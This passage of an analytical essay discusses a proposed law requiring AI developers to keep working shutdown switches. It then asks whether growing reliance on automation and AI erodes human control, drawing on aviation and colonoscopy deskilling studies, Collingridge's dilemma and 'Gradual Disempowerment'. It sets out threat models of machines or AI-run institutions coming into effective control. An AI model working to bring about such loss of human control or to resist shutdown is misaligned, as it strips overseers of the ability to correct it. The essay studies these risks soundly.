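An order would have to fit the danger, so officials might first have a company restrict users or disable one ability. The company would carry out the order, and the government would therefore have no switch of its own. Developers might also have to move services that depend on the model to a backup or an earlier version, and they would have to preserve the model so that the decision could be reversed. These two provisions resemble the arrangements that helped in the real cases.

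Unlike the letter of June 2026, the bill would at least tell companies beforehand what could get a model stopped. Rozenshtein had argued that Congress needed to set standards and a process if the government was going to switch such models on and off. Anthropic had said much the same in its statement, and complained that the June order met no such standard. Kessler seemed content with the existing powers. He told the House committee that companies now know his bureau has ways to limit their models if they don't cooperate voluntarily, a threat the June shutdown had made credible.

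Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a think tank that favours free markets, told Reason's *'AI Kill Switch Act' Won't Stop Rogue AI* (2026) that the government was very unlikely to be able to use the bill immediately against a cyber intrusion. He also expected companies to meet only the required standard, when they might otherwise have competed to be safer. His first point is fair for anything that happens in minutes, since an order has to pass through several departments and then a company. But the bill's other half, the duty to keep a working switch, doesn't depend on officials acting quickly. His second point would be stronger if he gave an example of companies competing on how well they could shut their models down.

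Another objection is that the switch would itself be dangerous, as the headline of the Washington Examiner's *An 'AI kill switch' won't stop doomsday. It will cause it* (2026) claims. This could be true in at least two ways. An attacker who gained control of the switch could use it against every service that ran on the model, much as the attackers in Ukraine used the distribution companies' own control equipment. Officials could also misuse it. Leaving the switch in the company's hands reduces the risk of official misuse more than the risk of attack.

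The fines are up to $2 million a day, or up to $20 million a day for disobeying an emergency order. The smallest company the bill covers earns $500 million a year from its system, or about $1.4 million a day. The larger fine would be nearly 15 times its daily earnings, so it would presumably obey. A company that earned $100 million a day from its model would lose five times as much by switching it off as by paying the larger fine. The fine alone wouldn't make that company obey, though it might still do so to protect its reputation or stay out of court.

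Newsom's objection to the Californian bill also applies to the federal one. Both select systems by what they cost to build, and the federal bill also considers what they earn. Neither number measures how badly people would fare without the system. A model that writes advertisements for half the world could fall under the federal bill, while a small program that holds a city's voltage steady would not, though losing the small program could do far more harm. It would be better to make the service that depends on the AI responsible for arranging a backup. A power company knows what its customers would lose, and it employs the people who would have to go out to the substations.

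## Does dependence weaken control over time?

The Ukrainian crews who restored power by hand in 2015 still knew their substations, which still had manual controls. But a company that hasn't needed manual operation for 30 years may let its crews retire and buy equipment without those controls. If this happened across enough of the services people rely on, people could lose control of their machines without ever deciding to give it up.

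The best-known statement of this worry comes from Theodore Kaczynski, the American terrorist known as the Unabomber, whose bombs killed three people and wounded many others over 17 years. The computer scientist Bill Joy read the passage in a book by the inventor Ray Kurzweil, which names its author only on the next page. Joy (2000), in *Why the future doesn't need us*, calls Kaczynski's actions murderous but admits that he "saw some merit in the reasoning". Set out in steps, it runs:

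1. Suppose that machines can do everything better than people.
2. People let machines make more and more decisions, because the machines' decisions bring better results.
3. The decisions that keep society running eventually become too complex for people to make intelligently.
4. By then people depend on the machines so heavily that "turning them off would amount to suicide".
5. People therefore have no practical choice but to accept all the machines' decisions, and the machines are in effective control.

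Kaczynski says people might easily drift into dependence on machines without the machines seizing power or anyone surrendering it. He also allows that people might keep control of the machines, but he expects that a tiny elite would then hold that control and everyone else would be at its mercy.

Step 4, Hamann's point about Zion, doesn't lead to step 5 by itself. People who can't turn off all their machines may still be able to reject one decision at a time. To show that they must accept every decision, Kaczynski needs step 3. But people can often judge a decision they couldn't have made. A passenger who can't fly a plane can still tell that it has landed in the wrong city. Judging is harder when the results take decades to appear, so the argument is more convincing about the upkeep of a dam than about the temperature of a house.

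The argument also needs a reason why people wouldn't notice what was happening and turn back. Kaczynski gives hardly any, but other writers have described processes that could explain it: people lose skills, dismantle the alternatives, discover the harm when change has become expensive, and come to want whatever the machines can provide.

### Losing the skill to take over

In "Ironies of Automation" (1983), the British psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge pointed out that automation in industrial plants and aircraft leaves operators with the hardest part of the job while removing the practice it requires. Designers automate the routine work and leave an operator to watch the machine and take over if it fails. Operators usually take over when something has gone wrong, which requires more skill than usual, but they may not have run the plant by hand for months. Watching the machine doesn't replace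 that practice, and people are bad at it. Bainbridge cited research in which even motivated people couldn't keep their attention for more than about half an hour on a display where almost nothing happened.

Bainbridge also saw that a newly automated plant can look safer than it is, because its first operators still have the skills they learned running it by hand. Their successors won't have those skills. The most reliable systems give operators the least practice, so they may need the most spending on training. She suggested simulators, or letting operators take manual control for a short time on every shift.

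For "The Retention of Manual Flying Skills in the Automated Cockpit" (2014), Stephen Casner and three colleagues put 16 airline pilots in a Boeing 747 simulator and varied how much of the automation worked. The pilots, even those who said they rarely practised, could still scan the instruments and handle the controls fairly well. They had more trouble with the mental tasks usually left to automation, such as keeping track of their position without a map display or recognising that an instrument had failed. The study was small, and it didn't test the pilots before they had flown automated aircraft, so it can't show how much skill they had lost.

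Crashes are even harder to interpret. A review in The New Atlantis recounts two from 2009 that the American writer Nicholas Carr discusses in *The Glass Cage*. In each, the autopilot disconnected, a pilot pulled back on the controls when he should have pushed forward, and everyone on board died, 277 people in all. Carr argues that automation had eroded the pilots' skills. But nobody can know whether these pilots would have done better with more practice, and the reviewers accept that automation has tended to make flying safer.

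### Two studies of doctors

Medicine offers better evidence, because doctors do the same examination thousands of times and record the results. In a colonoscopy, a doctor uses a camera to search the bowel for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. AI systems can now mark suspicious spots on the screen as the doctor works.

*Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) used the records of four Polish centres that installed an AI system at the end of 2021 and switched it on for some days and off for others. It compared 795 examinations from the three months before the system arrived with 648 from the three months afterwards, all done without AI. The 19 doctors were experienced, each with more than 2,000 colonoscopies. The share of examinations in which they found an adenoma fell from 28.4 to 22.4 per cent,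 a drop of 6 percentage points (95 per cent confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5).

Something other than AI may have caused some or all of the fall in detection rates. Poland suspended its bowel-screening programme in January 2022, which freed the centres to take more patients from their waiting lists, and the number of examinations rose by 74 per cent. The doctors were busier as a result and may have been seeing different patients. The centres with the highest detection rates at the start also had the largest falls, as one would expect if their rates in those first three months had been high by chance. The number of advanced adenomas, the more dangerous kind, found per examination hardly changed.

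Rogelberg (2025) reports that the result surprised Romańczyk, who suspected that over-reliance on AI was partly responsible. If so, the doctors may have been less attentive on the days without AI, rather than having forgotten how to find adenomas. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of research on AI and clinical reasoning, found no other study with direct evidence of clinicians losing skill.

A stronger study, *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, appeared in June 2026. Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026) followed 13 Norwegian doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies. Each doctor worked first without AI, then with it, then without it again. The researchers counted examinations that found a polyp (a growth) of at least 5 millimetres. This is quicker to record than an adenoma, which needs a laboratory test to confirm.

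| Doctors | Detection before AI | With AI | Without AI afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Poland, 19 experienced | 28.4% | 25.3% | 22.4%, while using AI on other days |
| Norway, 6 experienced | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2%, after AI was gone |
| Norway, 7 inexperienced | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3%, after AI was gone |

After the researchers adjusted for differences between patients, neither Norwegian group was significantly better or worse at the end than at the beginning. The inexperienced doctors found more polyps while they had the AI.

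Pedersen and colleagues suggest that the Polish doctors did worse because they were still using AI on other days, and that the effect may disappear once they stop using it altogether. Yuichi Mori, who worked on both studies, is well placed to compare them. But the Norwegian trial doesn't rule out a lasting loss of skill. The inexperienced doctors were learning throughout, which could hide such a loss, and three of the seven did 25 examinations or fewer in the last phase. For the experienced doctors, the estimated change in the odds of finding a polyp ranges from a fall of 24 per cent to a rise of 12 per cent. The Polish estimate ranges from a fall of 47 per cent to a fall of 11 per cent. A fall of between 11 and 24 per cent would fit both studies, though they counted slightly different things.

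A hospital can tolerate a temporary loss of skill because its doctors can practise until their results recover, but grid operators who have to take over at two in the morning need the skill immediately.

### Removing the alternatives

People also need equipment to use their skills, and they may stop checking it before they get rid of it. In 1995, according to The New Atlantis, damage to an antenna cut off the GPS on the cruise ship *Royal Majesty*, causing the ship to drift off its route for over 30 hours and run aground. The ship also carried a working receiver for Loran, an older radio navigation system, but the officers didn't compare its position with the one from the GPS.

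The US Coast Guard switched off its Loran radio navigation system in 2010. The government expected this to save about $190 million over five years, and the decision was easy to defend because few people still used the system. A fallback costs money every year but prevents no losses in most years, so there is always a reason to drop it from the next budget. Some fallbacks are easy to restore. The US Naval Academy largely stopped teaching navigation by the stars in the late 1990s and brought it back in 2015, partly because officers worried about attacks on GPS. Rebuilding a network of radio transmitters takes longer than bringing back a course.

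The British scholar David Collingridge explained in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980) why people may discover too late that they need an alternative. When a technology is new, people can change it easily but can't foresee the harm it will do. Collingridge recalled an early British royal commission on the motor car that considered dust from untarred roads the car's most serious problem. By the time people see the harm, so much else depends on the technology that changing it is slow and expensive.

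Suppose a town connects 1,000 homes a year to a new heating network and takes out their stoves. Putting a stove back costs £5,000, so undoing one year's work costs £5 million. The network has a defect that will cost the residents £30 million over its lifetime. If they discover it after one year, they can reverse the project for £5 million, but after eight years reversal costs £40 million and they do better to put up with the defect. The town then keeps a network it would never have chosen, even though nobody acted foolishly.

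Collingridge advised choosing technologies that are cheap to correct and whose faults show quickly. Connecting 1,000 homes and waiting three winters before connecting the rest would follow this advice, but it would delay heating for the other residents.

### Wanting what the machine provides

People ordinarily choose an end and then look for means to it, but they can also adapt to a technology by changing their ends to suit the means they already have. Winner, who collected theories of autonomous technology, called this "reverse adaptation". He thought that large technical organisations encourage it by looking for missions that suit their equipment, influencing the politicians who are supposed to regulate them, and promoting the needs that they serve. In the late 1950s, for example, American electricity companies gave medallions to all-electric homes and advertised such homes as a better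 way to live.

Reverse adaptation is hard to detect because people may achieve their goals more often after it happens. A town might once have wanted cheap, quiet heating that residents could repair themselves, but now want only a steady 20°C because that is what its system does well. It would then get what it wants every day. Chin and colleagues define control in terms of whether people reliably achieve their goals, so by their definition the town seems to have gained control.

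When Joy worried about people merging with robots, his friend Danny Hillis, a computer designer, told him that the changes would come gradually and that people would get used to them. Hillis meant to reassure him, but Winner would have seen getting used to such changes as part of the problem.

Still, a change of aims isn't always a loss. Some of the families in all-electric homes had been carrying coal, and they probably preferred the new arrangement. As with ventilator patients, it matters whether people had good information, real alternatives and a chance to reconsider. A town can judge such a change more easily if it writes down what it wants from a system before buying one.

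### Institutions that need people less

As well as losing control of the machines, people could lose control of the institutions that run them. Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) argue in *Gradual Disempowerment* that this could happen without any sudden advance in AI and without AI systems planning to take power.

Kulveit and colleagues say that companies, governments and cultures serve people fairly well because people influence them openly, by voting, striking or choosing what to buy, and because these institutions need people. A government needs workers to tax, officials to apply its laws, and police and soldiers who might refuse an order. They think it's easy to underestimate how much this need protects people, because nobody has seen a society without it. If AI does the work instead, the need shrinks, and the open forms of influence may weaken too, since a strike achieves little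 when the employer can replace the strikers.

Emerson's theory of power leads to the same conclusion, because AI would give a government a new source of what its people supply. Suppose workers pay £80 billion of a government's £100 billion revenue. If they all stopped working, the government would lose four-fifths of its income. If taxes on AI companies raised total revenue to £800 billion, the workers' £80 billion would be only a tenth of it. The government could then manage without them, even though they would be no poorer and it might spend more on them than ever.

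Kulveit and colleagues call this *relative* disempowerment, in which people stay prosperous but lose influence. In *absolute* disempowerment, people can't meet their basic needs, perhaps because AI businesses outbid them for land and energy. Much as in Butler's treatise, competition drives the process, because companies and states that insist on human oversight fall behind those that don't.

The roboticist Hans Moravec, whom Joy quotes, similarly feared that robot industries would raise prices beyond people's reach. He thought governments could tax the robots' output and support everybody in comfort, perhaps for a long time. Kulveit and colleagues reply that this only moves the problem, because people who live on payments from the state depend on it more than before, while the state depends on them less.

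They point to "rentier states", which live mainly on income such as oil revenue and have less need to tax their citizens. These governments can often ignore public opinion more easily. But a 2011 study by the political scientists Stephen Haber and Victor Menaldo followed countries over many decades and did not find that growing reliance on oil and minerals made them more authoritarian. Norway was a democracy before it found oil and has remained one. Oil states also still need people to staff their police forces and offices, so we can't learn from them what would happen if a government needed neither taxes nor staff.

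Retired people are another difficulty for the argument. They do little paid work and often pay less tax than they cost, yet many governments treat them generously because they vote. A defender could answer that the state needs pensioners' children, and that today's workers expect to retire. Both protections would be weaker if hardly anyone worked.

Published critics have questioned other steps. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) objects that gradual accounts, including this one, assume AI will keep progressing without interruption while people lose power. An interruption would give people time to respond. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* points out that handing over decisions doesn't by itself permanently disempower people. They may keep the right to decide, other ways of getting the work done, and institutions that can change the arrangement.

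Kulveit and colleagues anticipate the reply that people would notice and act. They answer that whoever gains an advantage in one area can use it in another, as tobacco companies once used their money to influence both politicians and public attitudes. They add that each AI system could do exactly what its owner asked while society as a whole drifted away from what people wanted. These points make their scenario harder to dismiss, but they don't show that the drift would be irreversible. Tobacco companies had money, political influence and addicted customers, yet many countries have severely restricted them.

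### Delegating to gain control

In *The Control Paradox* (2020), Ezio Di Nucci, a philosopher at the University of Copenhagen, notes that people usually introduce a technology to get more control over a task, and then fear that they have lost control because the technology is doing it. He argues that delegating a task can be a way of controlling it, and he extends the point to politics, where voters hand power to representatives in order to govern themselves better.

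On this view, losing a skill matters only if it leaves people worse at getting what they were after. The colonoscopy figures show how a gain and a loss can be weighed. Budzyń and colleagues cite 20 randomised trials in which AI raised detection by 8.1 percentage points on average. Suppose a doctor starts at 28.4 per cent, rises to 36.5 per cent with AI, and falls to 22.4 per cent without it. If AI is working in a share *s* of examinations, the doctor does better overall than before when

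36.5*s* + 22.4(1 − *s*) > 28.4

which is true when *s* is above about 0.43. A system that works nearly all the time passes easily, even though the doctor has become worse without it.

The Polish centres didn't see such a gain, since their rate with AI was only 25.3 per cent. Budzyń and colleagues also suspect that the trials exaggerate the benefit of AI. If doctors in a trial do worse on the days without AI because they have got used to having it, the AI looks better than it is.

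An average is also a poor guide when one failure can kill everybody. An air plant that runs perfectly for 999 days and then stops for good has an excellent average, but residents would be safer with one that broke down every month and could be repaired by them. Di Nucci's argument is therefore most convincing for tasks like colonoscopy, where mistakes are separate and other doctors can help, and least convincing for a service that a whole city needs every hour.

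Societies have also replaced systems they relied on heavily, as Japan did for several years with its reactors. Between 1967 and 1977, Britain's gas industry converted about 13 million homes from gas made mostly from coal or oil to natural gas, and fitters had to adapt or replace the appliances in each one. Collingridge's problem of expensive change was real, but a national organisation with money and a better fuel overcame it. The conversion didn't make people less dependent on gas. Many of those households later installed gas central heating, and people now need piped gas more than their grandparents did.

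### Telling the two views apart

Both sides expect people to hand more work to machines, so the amount of delegation can't settle the dispute. Kulveit and colleagues propose tracking AI's share of the economy, the proportion of major company decisions that AI mostly makes, and how much AI systems spend without supervision. These would be useful warnings, but Di Nucci could accept all the figures and say that people were getting more of what they wanted. Researchers would learn more by watching what happens when people try to do without a machine, or want something different from what it is doing.

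| What to observe | If dependence is weakening control | If delegation is working |
|---|---|---|
| Performance with the machine off | It falls, and practice doesn't restore it in time | It holds up, or recovers quickly enough |
| Deliberate errors in the machine's advice during a drill | Operators catch fewer each year | Operators catch as many as before |
| Changing to another system | It takes longer and costs more each year | It stays affordable |
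| Disagreements over what the system should do | People give way or lower their aims | People get the system changed |
| Governments that live on taxes from AI | Policy follows voters' wishes less closely | Policy follows them as closely as before |

The answers may differ between services, and one bad result doesn't necessarily mean that people are losing control. If operators' manual skills fade but an independent backup takes over reliably, they may no longer need those skills. It would be more worrying if skills faded, the backup disappeared and the cost of changing systems rose in the same place, because each makes the others harder to reverse.

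A power company could run a fair test by choosing half its operators at random to practise manual control every week, and giving every operator the same surprise drill after a year. It should begin while it still employs people who once ran the grid with less automation, because after they retire it will have no way of knowing how good its operators used to be.
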